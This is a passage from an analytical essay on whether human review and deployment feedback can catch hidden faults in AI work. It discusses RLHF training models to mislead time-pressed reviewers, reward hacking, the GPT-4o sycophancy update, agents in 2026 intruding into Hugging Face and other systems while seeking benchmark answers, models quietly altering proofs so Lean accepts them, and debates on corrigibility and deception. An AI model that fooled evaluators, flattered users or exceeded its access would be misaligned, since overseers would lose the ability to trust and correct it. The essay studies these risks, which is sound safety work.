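The FrontierMath reviewers were experts and still missed errors. GPQA, a benchmark that David Rein and colleagues introduced in 2023, tested how well people do with plenty of time but no expertise in the field. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises its design. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 four-option multiple-choice questions and tried to make them impossible to answer by searching the web. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34 percent right after spending more than half an hour on average with unrestricted web access. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the field got 65 percent, or 74 percent after discounting mistakes that the experts identified in retrospect.

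Guessing alone gives 25 percent. Suppose a person knows the answer to a fraction *k* of the questions and guesses the rest. The expected score is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so

*k* = (score − 0.25) / 0.75

This gives 12 percent for the outsiders and 53 percent for the experts. On this simple model, clever outsiders with half an hour and the web got less than a quarter of the way to what the experts knew. With a month per question they would presumably have done better, but by then they would be learning the field. The experts' own score is also a reason not to treat a single specialist's verdict as ground truth.

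Unlike someone taking a test, a reviewer sees a proposed answer and the argument for it. A good argument can make a correct answer easier to recognise, but a persuasive argument for a wrong answer can leave the reviewer worse off than having no argument.

Models have since overtaken the human scores. When GPQA appeared, GPT-4 scored 39 percent on the Diamond subset, 198 questions that both expert validators had answered correctly and most of the outsiders had got wrong. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* now lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3 percent, and Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* no longer includes new models because scores have reached the ceiling. The human scores of 34 and 65 percent are for the full set, so they can't fairly be compared with scores on Diamond, where the expert validators scored 100 percent by construction.

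This means the payments firm can now get a good deal of graduate-level knowledge for the price of a query. If the firm can rely on the model's answer, a fault that once took a rare specialist to find may now be one that nobody has observed yet, rather than one that no affordable check can observe. But some human expert already knew the answer to every question in GPQA. A near-perfect score is therefore little evidence of how a model would report something like the weak constants, where no expert could have written the answer key.

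### Training a model against hurried reviewers

An error in an answer key doesn't change, but a model in training makes thousands of attempts, and the algorithm reinforces whatever passes the check. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how this affects human reviewers. They used two models of about seven billion parameters, small by current standards. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems.

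The researchers trained the first model in two ways. In one, the reward came from a model trained to imitate people's judgments on this task. In the other, it came from a model trained on the general preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model. Reviewers in a pilot had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own, so the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This reward matched the reviewers' judgments almost as well as the reviewers agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

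Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program. The students could write tests and run the code. Both groups earned more money for correct judgments, and neither knew whether an output came from before or after the training.

| | Answers, task reward | Answers, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
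| Change in human approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Share of judgments that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three experiments. With the general reward it fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that uses the result to illustrate how training can cause a sudden shift to a new style of behaviour. The last row of the table gives the faults that reviewers missed, so their sensitivity to wrong programs fell from about 0.70 to 0.52. With the task reward, readers were wrong more often than if they had chosen between the two answers at random. Neither group put in less effort. Readers used the full three minutes before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the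 trained model and wrote slightly more tests.

Wen and colleagues could count these mistakes because they had ground truth. Three to five readers without a time limit had settled the correct answer to each question, and the programming benchmark had an average of 34 tests per problem. Any developer could have used the same slower checks, so every failure in the study was merely unobserved. Wen and colleagues point out that spot checks by developers might not reveal the problem, because developers can be misled in the same way as other people.

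However, the result is now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and experiments and concluded that major bugs made the training setup unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward. They also concluded that these bugs may largely account for a significant portion of the findings. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They call this empirical evidence partial, but argue that the bugs alone are enough to threaten the conclusions.

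As a control, the original study by Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on ground truth. Correctness improved, which they took as a sign that their implementation worked. But this control replaced the rewards that imitated human judgment, so it could not show whether those rewards were sound. The people in the study did approve more wrong outputs from the trained models, but the critique puts in doubt whether ordinary RLHF, properly implemented, produces models like these. For now the experiment is weak support for the general argument about models fooling evaluators, which rests mainly on the incentives that training creates. The bugs are a good example of a failure that was merely unobserved. The paper passed review at a leading conference, and other researchers found the problems when they spent time on the code.

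### What a falling fault rate can hide

Another example with invented numbers shows why improvement under review is hard to interpret. Of 1,000 outputs, 80 have faults that the reviewers supplying the feedback can see, and another 20 have faults they can't. Training removes 90 percent of the visible faults, so 8 remain, and the visible fault rate falls from 8 percent to 0.8 percent. If training doesn't affect the invisible faults, they make up 20 of the 28 that remain, and their share of all faults rises from 20 percent to 71 percent.

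An optimist can answer that training rarely works so narrowly. A model that learns to make fewer mistakes of one sort will probably make fewer of other sorts as well. If *c* is the carry-over, the fraction of invisible faults that disappear along with the visible ones, the new invisible share is

20(1 − *c*) / [20(1 − *c*) + 8]

The share is 56 percent when *c* is 0.5. It stays at 20 percent when *c* is 0.9, the same fraction as for the visible faults. Carry-over can also be negative, as in the last row below, where the model has learned to disguise a quarter of the 72 faults that seem to have gone.

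| Effect of training on invisible faults | Visible faults left | Invisible faults left | All faults left | Invisible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 20 | 28 | 71% |
| Half disappear | 8 | 10 | 18 | 56% |
| 90 percent disappear | 8 | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| 18 new ones appear | 8 | 38 | 46 | 83% |

The reviewers see the same 0.8 percent in every row. A developer who assumes that all faults declined together will estimate that 10 remain, when there may be 28 or 46. Optimists and pessimists can therefore agree about the visible improvement while disagreeing about the size of *c*.

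A larger invisible share does no harm by itself. In the first row, the outputs have as many invisible faults as before and far fewer visible ones, so the firm is better off. But if the firm takes 0.8 percent as proof of general reliability, it may let the agent write ten times as many patches and have people read fewer of them. The agent would then produce ten times as many invisible faults, and fewer people would be able to notice one by chance.

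For merely unobserved failures, the firm can find out roughly which row it is in by taking random outputs from before and after the training and applying a slower, better check to both. Suppose a ninety-minute review catches every fault that the usual reviewers miss. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in those faults from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level, the firm needs about 530 outputs from each model, or some 1,600 hours of review. Detecting a fall from 2 percent to 1 percent takes about 2,300 outputs from each, or nearly 7,000 hours. Confirming partial carry-over therefore takes a lot of review time even when a suitable check exists. For faults that show only in use, the firm would need trials instead of reading.

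### How far the fixes carry over

Training against visible faults may also reduce invisible ones, depending largely on whether the two have a common cause. Suppose the agent often leaves out error handling and also writes token bugs, both because it doesn't trace what happens to each request. Feedback about the missing error handling might teach it to trace requests, which would reduce both faults. Or it might teach the agent to wrap every function in error handling, which would leave the token bugs in place. Reviewers would approve the work in either case, so their scores can't show which lesson the agent has learned.

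The programs in the study by Wen and colleagues looked more like the result of the narrow lesson. The students often began by searching for code that breaks on extreme inputs, for instance by reading past the end of a list. After training, the model wrote less such code but didn't solve more problems. Its programs also became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests. Its faulty programs could pass all of a student's tests, while the original model's faulty programs typically failed the first one. In one pair, the trained model's program passed only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's tests and the original model's passed 58.3 percent, but a student's test exposed only the original model's program. These are selected examples from an experiment whose training setup is in dispute, so they show what narrow learning could look like but are poor evidence of how common it is.

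In the control that used ground truth, the reward covered the faults that hurried people miss. Correctness improved, and approval of wrong outputs rose much less than when the reward imitated human judgment. This supports using the expensive check in training where a developer can afford it. But on the reading task, the reward covered only the chosen answer, not the explanation. The model's improvement at choosing answers carried over little to its explanations, which stayed unconvincing, and readers often answered that they were unsure.

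The corrected rerun by Chandna and colleagues somewhat supports the optimists. In it, they found no sign that training made the model better at misleading people, which is evidence against the last row of the table. The result doesn't distinguish between the other three rows, because training can leave faults that reviewers can't see without making the model more misleading.

Evidence from mathematics gives a reason to expect carry-over to vary with difficulty. A program can compare a final answer with the key using very little compute, but a person has to read the solution to find a faulty step. *ProcessBench* (2024) counted how many solutions with correct final answers contained a faulty step. The proportion was consistently higher on harder problems, for every model tested. A correct final answer is therefore weaker evidence of sound reasoning on harder problems. The study did not measure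 how training changes this proportion, and the models it tested are now old. But its results are a reason for caution about assuming that carry-over measured on easy tasks will be the same on hard ones. That assumption is close to the hope that a model trained to be honest on easy cases will stay honest on hard ones.

The same uncertainty applies to the sharp fall in misaligned behaviour that Leike reported for Anthropic's models in 2025. Some of the improvement probably carried over, because a model that has stopped blackmailing people in tests has likely changed in other ways too. But *c* can't be determined from the judge model's scores. Measuring it requires a second, better check, like the full set of tests that Wen and colleagues kept back for measurement.

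The firm has no better check to hold back for the weak constants, so it has to extrapolate from faults it can count. The extrapolation may be right. If reviewers keep rejecting home-made components for ordinary bugs, the agent may learn to use a well-studied generator from a standard library, and the weak constants will disappear without anyone having known about them. The firm could confirm the switch by checking which generator the agent calls. But the agent may instead learn to build home-made components that pass more of the reviewers' tests, in which case the visible fault rate would improve just as much while the weak constants remained.

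## Waiting for consequences after deployment

A developer who has run out of checks before release can still put the work into use and see what goes wrong. Use provides a much larger sample than testing. If a fault harms one user in a million each week, a week-long trial with 10,000 users has about a 1 percent chance of including a victim, while a service with 500 million weekly users would have about 500 victims a week. Customers also do things that no tester thought of, and they report problems for free. Optimists rely on this when they expect feedback to expose behavior that fools evaluators early enough.

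### Four conditions

Use reveals a failure in time to help only if four conditions hold:

1. The harm is visible, so that somebody notices it.
2. The harm is traceable to the output that caused it.
3. The harm appears early, before much more depends on the faulty work.
4. The harm is reversible, or at least small enough to absorb.

The token bug at the payments firm meets all four conditions. Other faults would fail different ones. If the agent's code rounds every currency conversion down by a fraction of a cent, no customer will notice. If customers start to leave after a month in which the firm installed 1,200 patches, the firm will see the loss but may never learn which patch caused it. A counter that runs out of values after three years will fail after dozens of other programs have come to depend on it. And if a script deletes the only copy of last year's transaction records, the firm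 may find out within the hour and know which script did it, but it can't get the records back.

Reviewers with enough time could have found every one of these faults, so they count as failures nobody had observed yet. Waiting for faults to appear in use can therefore be a poor check even when a better one is affordable.

The third condition matters because faulty patches accumulate until the firm learns of the fault. If the agent writes 40 patches a day, 1 percent of them share a fault, and the firm learns of it after *D* days, about 0.4*D* faulty patches are in use by then. That is 2 patches after five days and about 34 after twelve weeks.

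### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The optimists' best example is an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The users were acting as evaluators, and training made the model better at pleasing them.

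Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, yet no evaluation in its release process measured it. The company gave the good test results more weight than the testers' unease and released the new version.

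The A/B test was unlikely to detect flattery. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the new training reward included some of the same reactions. A model that had learned to flatter users would do well in the test for the same reason it did well in training.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday, four days after the first users received the update, it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

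The case meets the four conditions fairly well. Anyone could see the flattery in the model's replies. The change happened on a known date, so people could compare the model with the one they had used the week before. The problem appeared within days. OpenAI still had the old version, although it could not undo anything people had done on the new model's advice.

The failure had gone unobserved, but a test for sycophancy would probably have caught it. OpenAI said it was adding such tests to its release process and would block a launch over problems like deception or hallucination even when A/B results look good. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave the broader diagnosis that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Experience exposed the fault, and OpenAI then set out to improve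 the evaluator as well as the model, much as the optimists would predict.

The shift was probably noticed and undone quickly partly because it was large. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If the same shift had come in five equal steps, each would have been harder to notice, and undoing the latest would have removed only a fifth of it.

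Some of the people who noticed were not at risk themselves, which also helped. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated it. ChatGPT supplied them. Because the user was pretending, they could see at once that the reply was bad, whereas someone with the illness might have been grateful for it. The same is true of less dramatic errors. If a model agrees in a sober tone with a customer's mistaken reading of a contract, the customer has little reason to complain until the contract matters.

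### How long the incidents of 2026 took to surface

In 2026, AI agents got into computer systems without permission, and the companies involved took longer to work out what had happened.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew, or confirmation came | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | April 24–25, 2025 | April 27, 2025 | 2–3 days |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | July 11–13, 2026 | July 20, 2026 | 7–9 days |
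| Access to a Medicare portal | June 18, 2026 | August 2026 | 6–11 weeks |
| Breaches in tests of Gemini | May 2026 | September 2026 | 3–5 months |

The harm from the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, was visible well before anybody could trace it. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack that same day, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI took four more days to realise that its own models were behind it. The public learned this on July 21, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports.

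The delay also depends on when the count starts. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports OpenAI's finding that the underlying behaviour emerged in its research environment more than two months before the intrusion, so counting from then, feedback took at least that long to reach the developer.

In the case involving Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, OpenAI reported the access to the government on September 10, twelve weeks after it happened. For the Gemini tests, the date of confirmation is only the latest possible date of discovery, because somebody may have known earlier.

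These incidents were trespasses that left traces in computer systems, not cases of evaluator-fooling. The Hugging Face case comes close, because the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass a benchmark test (Fortune, 2026). A score earned with those answers would have been a clear case of evaluator-fooling. But Hugging Face detected the intrusion, not an inflated score. If an agent inflated its score without leaving the developer's own machines, no outside victim would notice and report it.

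A list of incidents like this also makes failures seem to surface sooner than they do. Suppose that 100 failures happen this month, and that 50 come to light within a month while the other 50 take ten years. Somebody who reads the log two years from now will see only the first 50 and may conclude that failures surface within a month. The log can't show how many failures have yet to surface. The dates in the table therefore show how long it takes to trace a noticeable trespass, but readers can learn very little from them about faults like the weak constants.

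### Goods that buyers can't judge after using them

Economists have long studied markets in which buyers can't fully judge what they bought by using it. They distinguish search goods such as clothes, which a buyer can inspect before paying, from experience goods such as wine, which a buyer can judge by using them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods. They define credence qualities as worthwhile ones that "cannot be evaluated in normal use", because assessing them takes additional costly information (quoted in Rehsmann, Roussillon and Schweinzer, 2023, *Contesting Fake News*). Their example is the removal of an appendix. The operation was worth having only if the organ was diseased, and the patient can't tell that from feeling well afterwards.

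*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) explains that the term has since acquired two meanings. In some studies, buyers can observe how well off they are afterwards but don't know what they needed. A driver knows that the car runs, but not whether it needed the new part. In other studies, buyers know what they want but can't observe whether they got it, as with organic food or tuna from dolphin-friendly boats. The weak constants are closer to the second meaning, because using the generator doesn't show whether anyone can predict its numbers.

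In the car example, if the mechanic does too little, the car breaks down again and the customer complains. If the mechanic replaces a whole cooler when a new gasket would have been enough, the customer drives away satisfied. Customer feedback therefore discourages only the first fault. Similarly, retraining an agent on complaints would remove only the faults that cause complaints.

Hidden faults are common when somebody pays to look for them, even in trades that have had plenty of paying customers for years. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) describes a study in which a patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them (27.8 percent) recommended treatment. In undercover visits to car mechanics, more than half of the repairs were unnecessary. In a study of life insurance agents in India, as few as 5 percent of recommendations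 suited the customer.

But the researchers could count these faults because they had already established that the patient's teeth were healthy. Most failures in credence markets are therefore merely unobserved, and a second expert or an undercover visit will expose them. The weak constants are a harder case than anything in this literature because the firm has no second expert to check them.

Dulleck and colleagues tested possible remedies in an experiment with 936 participants, who traded as buyers and sellers. Buyers did not know whether they needed a cheap service or an expensive one, while sellers did. The researchers varied four things independently, which gave 16 different markets:

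- *liability*, meaning that sellers had to provide a service good enough for the buyer's problem;
- *verifiability*, meaning that sellers could charge only for the service they had actually provided;
- *reputation*, meaning that buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before;
- *competition*, meaning that buyers could choose among several sellers.

Liability was crucial to the market's efficiency. Verifiability had at best a minor effect, and reputation had little influence. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability it did not make the market more efficient, because sellers often provided too little.

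The reputation result is evidence against relying on experience alone, especially since buyers could tell from their payoff when they had received too little service. However, buyers knew only their own history with a seller, not how that seller had treated others, whereas the complaints about GPT-4o were public. Dulleck and colleagues also cite earlier experiments on experience goods by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, in which reputation did improve the market. Feedback seems to work better where use reveals quality, which fits the distinction between the two kinds of hidden failure. But a laboratory market is very different from training a model.

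Liability doesn't solve the problem of the weak constants either. In the experiment, the rules simply prevented sellers from providing too little, but a real court has to establish that the service was inadequate. To do that, it would need an expert witness who could explain what was wrong with the generator.

### When single errors do little harm

Paul Christiano has described a setting in which waiting for consequences is safe by assumption. He calls a situation low-stakes if nobody cares much about any small number of decisions, only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. This requires, among other things, that AI systems can't corrupt their own training quickly or seize control of resources from people.

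He also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, *k* the number of decisions that pass before training can take account of the latest data, and *T* the total number of decisions. The goal is for the total loss, compared with what an aligned model would have achieved, to grow no faster than

ρ*k*√*T*

Dividing this by *T* gives an average loss per decision of ρ*k*/√*T*, which shrinks as decisions accumulate. If a bad decision costs at most 1 dollar and retraining lags by 100 decisions, then, ignoring constant factors, the limit on the average loss after 10,000 decisions is 1 dollar per decision. That limit is uninformative, since no decision can cost more than 1 dollar. The limit falls to 10 cents after a million decisions and 1 cent after 100 million.

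The reasoning behind the goal is that a system may do badly for a while on unfamiliar inputs, but retraining on those inputs corrects it, and the loss in the meantime is small. For simple learning problems (those with a convex loss, where training can't get stuck in a poor solution), the total loss provably grows only with √*T*. Neural networks don't meet this requirement, but Christiano expects something similar to hold for them because the experiments he knows of are broadly consistent with it.

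The low-stakes assumption guarantees the third and fourth conditions but not the first two. Errors come to light before they add up to much, and no single error is a disaster. But the argument depends on training with the true value of each decision, which Christiano acknowledges nobody can compute, partly because the best choice may depend on facts that people get no feedback on for years. He uses the low-stakes setting to isolate this difficulty. He argues that AI could still cause huge trouble if people can't understand what it is doing, even if every change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days.

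Suppose the payments firm lets an agent settle disputes over charges of a few dollars. The agent can often infer from patterns in the data which party is lying, but the staff can't, and no later event reveals the truth. The firm retrains the agent every night on customers' ratings of its decisions. Each error costs only a few dollars and feedback arrives quickly, but after a million disputes the agent may have become very good at writing letters that satisfy both parties and no better at telling who is lying. The √*T* limit would apply to the ratings, because those are what training improves.

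Some optimists think that current training methods have largely solved the low-stakes version of alignment, and that the remaining danger is abrupt, irreversible action. This is plausible for tasks where people can tell good decisions from bad ones, but much less certain for disputes like these or for the hard fuzzy tasks on which Leike reports little progress.

The weak constants don't belong in the low-stakes setting, because the single decision to use them puts every account at risk. Developers can bring more of their work into that setting by reducing ρ and *k*, for instance by limiting what an agent may change without approval, releasing updates to a few users first, and keeping old versions ready to restore.

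### Whether people can iterate on problems they don't see

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth argues that humanity probably survives advanced AI if people can see problems and fix them one after another, so work to reduce extinction risk should concentrate on cases where this process breaks down. Sudden jumps in capability and deliberate deception are well-known causes, but he thinks that simpler ones, such as hiding problems or not knowing what to look for, are more robust.

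In one of his examples, somebody asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that fits in a garage. The design works, and its owner shares the plans. Nobody asked the model whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb. It would have answered yes, but nothing in the request prompted a warning. Testing the generator as a power source would not have raised the question either. This failure is merely unobserved, because a single question would have exposed it. It would still be catastrophic, so the distinction between the two kinds of failure is not one of severity.

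His historical example is leaded petrol. Lead made engines run more smoothly, but its harm to people was not obvious and took a long time to appear. A test would have had to run for decades on a large scale to reveal that harm, and the world in effect ran that test by using leaded petrol.

A commenter on the essay objected that how well iteration works is a matter of degree. Fields differ in how quickly they get feedback, how good it is and how often they can try again, and researchers can often restate a problem to iterate on part of it. The commenter also saw little sense in concentrating on cases where iteration fails if nobody can make progress there. Someone who replied agreed that making hidden problems visible enough to iterate on is one of the main approaches, and gave this as the central reason to value interpretability, the study of what happens inside models.

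The objection is right about most of the failures in this section. Their delays ran from days to months, and a developer can shorten such delays with better logs and faster reporting. The objection applies less to the weak constants, because there is nothing to report until somebody makes the fault visible.

Max Harms gave a longer answer in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* in October 2025. He imagines an AI roughly equal to a thousand very clever people working together. Its developers have trained it to be corrigible, that is, to accept correction and shutdown, but the training is imperfect, so the AI is only approximately corrigible. Interpretability experts examine it, security staff look for ways it could escape, and a cautious and wise person is in charge. Harms asks whether such a team could improve the AI step by step until it was fully corrigible.

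He sorts the dangers into three groups and guesses how likely each is to end in disaster, at 25 percent for jumps in capability, 50 percent for deception and hidden problems, and 70 percent for confusion about what corrigibility is. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is

0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 0.11

Harms also thinks the plan would probably fail, and he calls attempting it reckless. He disagrees with Wentworth about whether anyone can know in advance that it would fail.

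In the discussion below the essay, Wentworth replies that training can select for output that sounds as if an AI has searched its own mind for schemes, but can't select for the search itself. Harms compares this to a student who passes algebra tests. An examiner can set harder questions, leave the room and ask for an essay on the principles, and every pass is further evidence that the student knows algebra, even though a sceptic can always say that the student might be cheating or has memorised a few tricks.

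Wentworth thinks this way of reasoning mostly fails in practice. He says that when people measure something easy as a stand-in for something hard, they are usually so wrong about the connection that the result is as likely to mislead them as to help. Harms asks whether plenty of other fields make progress despite similar problems. Wentworth answers that they mostly don't. He says some fields avoid the problem, for instance through market feedback, which can work if enough customers can recognise faults, but the rest tend to stagnate or fake their progress.

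The GPT-4o case partly supports both Wentworth and Harms. OpenAI had two indirect signs of how the model would behave. The A/B test misled the company, as Wentworth would expect, while the testers' vague unease pointed in the right direction, and within days real use showed which sign was right. But Harms's algebra examiner has the answer key to the harder questions, whereas a reviewer who wanted to set the agent a harder test on its constants would already have to know the mathematics. Harms's argument is therefore strongest where people can still write the test, which they can't do for a fault that only the model can recognise.

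### Harm that becomes visible too late

The objection that unobservable failures make no difference to anyone is correct only for failures that never have any effect. Other failures may have effects that people observe but blame on something else, as when the payments firm hunts for a stolen password list, or may not have had an effect yet. A record that shows no failures is consistent with all three cases.

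How much a quiet record is worth depends on how soon the fault would have shown itself. Suppose that a patch has a 10 percent chance of containing the token bug, and that if it does, some customer will notice with a 50 percent chance each week. After eight quiet weeks, Bayes' rule puts the chance of a bug at

0.1 × 0.5⁸ / (0.1 × 0.5⁸ + 0.9) ≈ 0.0004

or about 1 in 2,300. Waiting has been an excellent check. Now suppose that a generator has a 10 percent chance of being weak, and that if it is, there is a 2 percent chance each year that a thief discovers how to break it. After ten quiet years the chance that it is weak is

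0.1 × 0.98¹⁰ / (0.1 × 0.98¹⁰ + 0.9) ≈ 0.083

Ten years without an incident have lowered the estimate from 10 percent to about 8.3 percent.

Meanwhile, other firms have taken the lack of observed failures as proof that the generator is safe. If one firm used it in the first year and 1,000 use it after the tenth, the expected number of firms that a thief could rob in the following year has grown about 800-fold, from 0.002 to about 1.7, although the evidence has hardly changed. When the harm becomes visible, it can hit every firm at once, and no firm can reverse the payments that thieves have already made with forged tokens.

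The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the discovery rate. At 30 percent a year, ten years without an incident would lower the chance that the generator is weak to about 0.3 percent. But a firm that can't see the fault usually can't estimate the discovery rate either. It can still limit the harm from a discovery by using several unrelated generators, capping how much money can leave an account in a day, and being ready to replace any generator within hours. These precautions keep the harm small enough to absorb even if the firm never learns which of its generators is weak.

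## Using AI critics, debate and formal proof to make a check affordable

Precautions like these limit the damage from a fault that nobody can see. A developer can also try to make the fault visible sooner by having machines do most of the checking and leaving people a judgment they are able to make. Much of the hope for this approach comes from the claim that evaluating work is easier than producing it, which Leike treats as a general principle in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*.

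### Where judging is easier than producing

One of Leike's examples is a bug in code, which a reviewer can easily confirm once somebody names the line and the input. He sees the same pattern in sport, where spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and in shopping, where people choose between smartphones they could not build. His example from computer science is the class of problems called NP, in which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly, though finding the proof may be very hard. For instance, finding two smaller numbers whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes only one multiplication.

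The definition of NP guarantees a short proof only when the answer is yes. As in Arbital's examples, there can be a short proof that a fault exists even when there could be none that it is absent, so Leike's principle is most convincing when the judge has to confirm a fault that someone has pointed out. But a reviewer who approves a patch is judging that no fault remains, and Leike says that an assistant can find real bugs in code and still miss others.

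He also concedes that cryptography provides exceptions, since encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption. The weak constants are one such exception.

Proofs in research mathematics are also hard to check. First Proof, an early 2026 challenge, set ten unpublished problems from mathematicians' own work. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes correctness on these problems as hard to establish without expert review. OpenAI thought at least five of its ten attempts were probably right, but experts found that another attempt it had been confident in was wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. In the organisers' own test, AI systems produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. Generating a plausible proof with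 a model now costs much less than having a specialist read one.

### Formal proof

Formal proof requires the least from the judge. Someone writes the theorem and every step of the argument in a language such as Lean, and a program checks that each step follows from what came before. The program rejects a gap however persuasive the surrounding text is, so people can know the argument is valid without following it. They still have to read the formal statement of the theorem and decide whether it matches what they meant.

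Formal proof can greatly reduce how much a checker has to read. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten results by one of the company's models. The written versions filled 249 pages, but according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a company blog post, a checker had to read only twelve formal statements.

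In October OpenAI published another 722 manuscripts, this time with formal proofs for only some of them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems, and that OpenAI grouped the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean proof in late November. OpenAI warned that some of the results without one could contain errors.

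Within a day, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts; it also revised fourteen more. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a sign error broke a central argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two relied on. Infobae credits outside experts with finding that error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays the company's statement that its own audit found the errors. Either way, an ordinary reading exposed the failure, so it was one nobody had observed yet rather than one no affordable check could observe.

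The manuscripts without a formal proof will take much longer to read, because the judge has as much to check as before. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. He considered seven of them relevant, and only one had a formal proof, Infobae reports. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he thinks some of the proofs without Lean verification contain errors, possibly serious ones.

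Formalising the result in Lean might not have exposed the sign error. If the result is false, Lean won't accept any proof of it. But if the result is true, the model that writes the Lean version may correct the error without mentioning it, and the written paper stays wrong.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a small example of such a repair. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The faulty proof factors the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. ChatGPT found the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a proof that Lean accepted. The theorem is true and now has a valid proof, but a user who concluded that the original argument was valid would be mistaken.

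Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. One lemma in OpenAI's paper states that bounding a function's derivatives up to order *m* + 4 is enough to control the derivatives of a related function up to order *m*. The closest Lean version needs bounds on derivatives up to order *m* + 5, so it proves less. Elsewhere, the Lean proof uses a different argument to reach a different bound. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

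They attribute such mismatches to the test for success, which is whether Lean accepts some proof of the theorem. The model revises its Lean version until it passes, and nothing checks whether that version still follows the written argument. This doesn't matter to a mathematician who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it does matter to one who wants to build on a particular lemma in the paper, because the Lean code may not prove that lemma.

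Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. This rules out a translator guaranteed to be faithful on every text, but a mathematician can still read twelve particular statements carefully.

The payments firm would have to write its own statements to prove, such as that the server never accepts a token after its owner has logged out. A proof would rule out the token bug completely, which no number of reviews can do, but only if the statement covers requests that arrive in any order. If it describes a server that handles one request at a time, the proof is still valid but the bug remains. An engineer might notice the omission by reading a page of definitions, which is much less work than tracing the code for ninety minutes.

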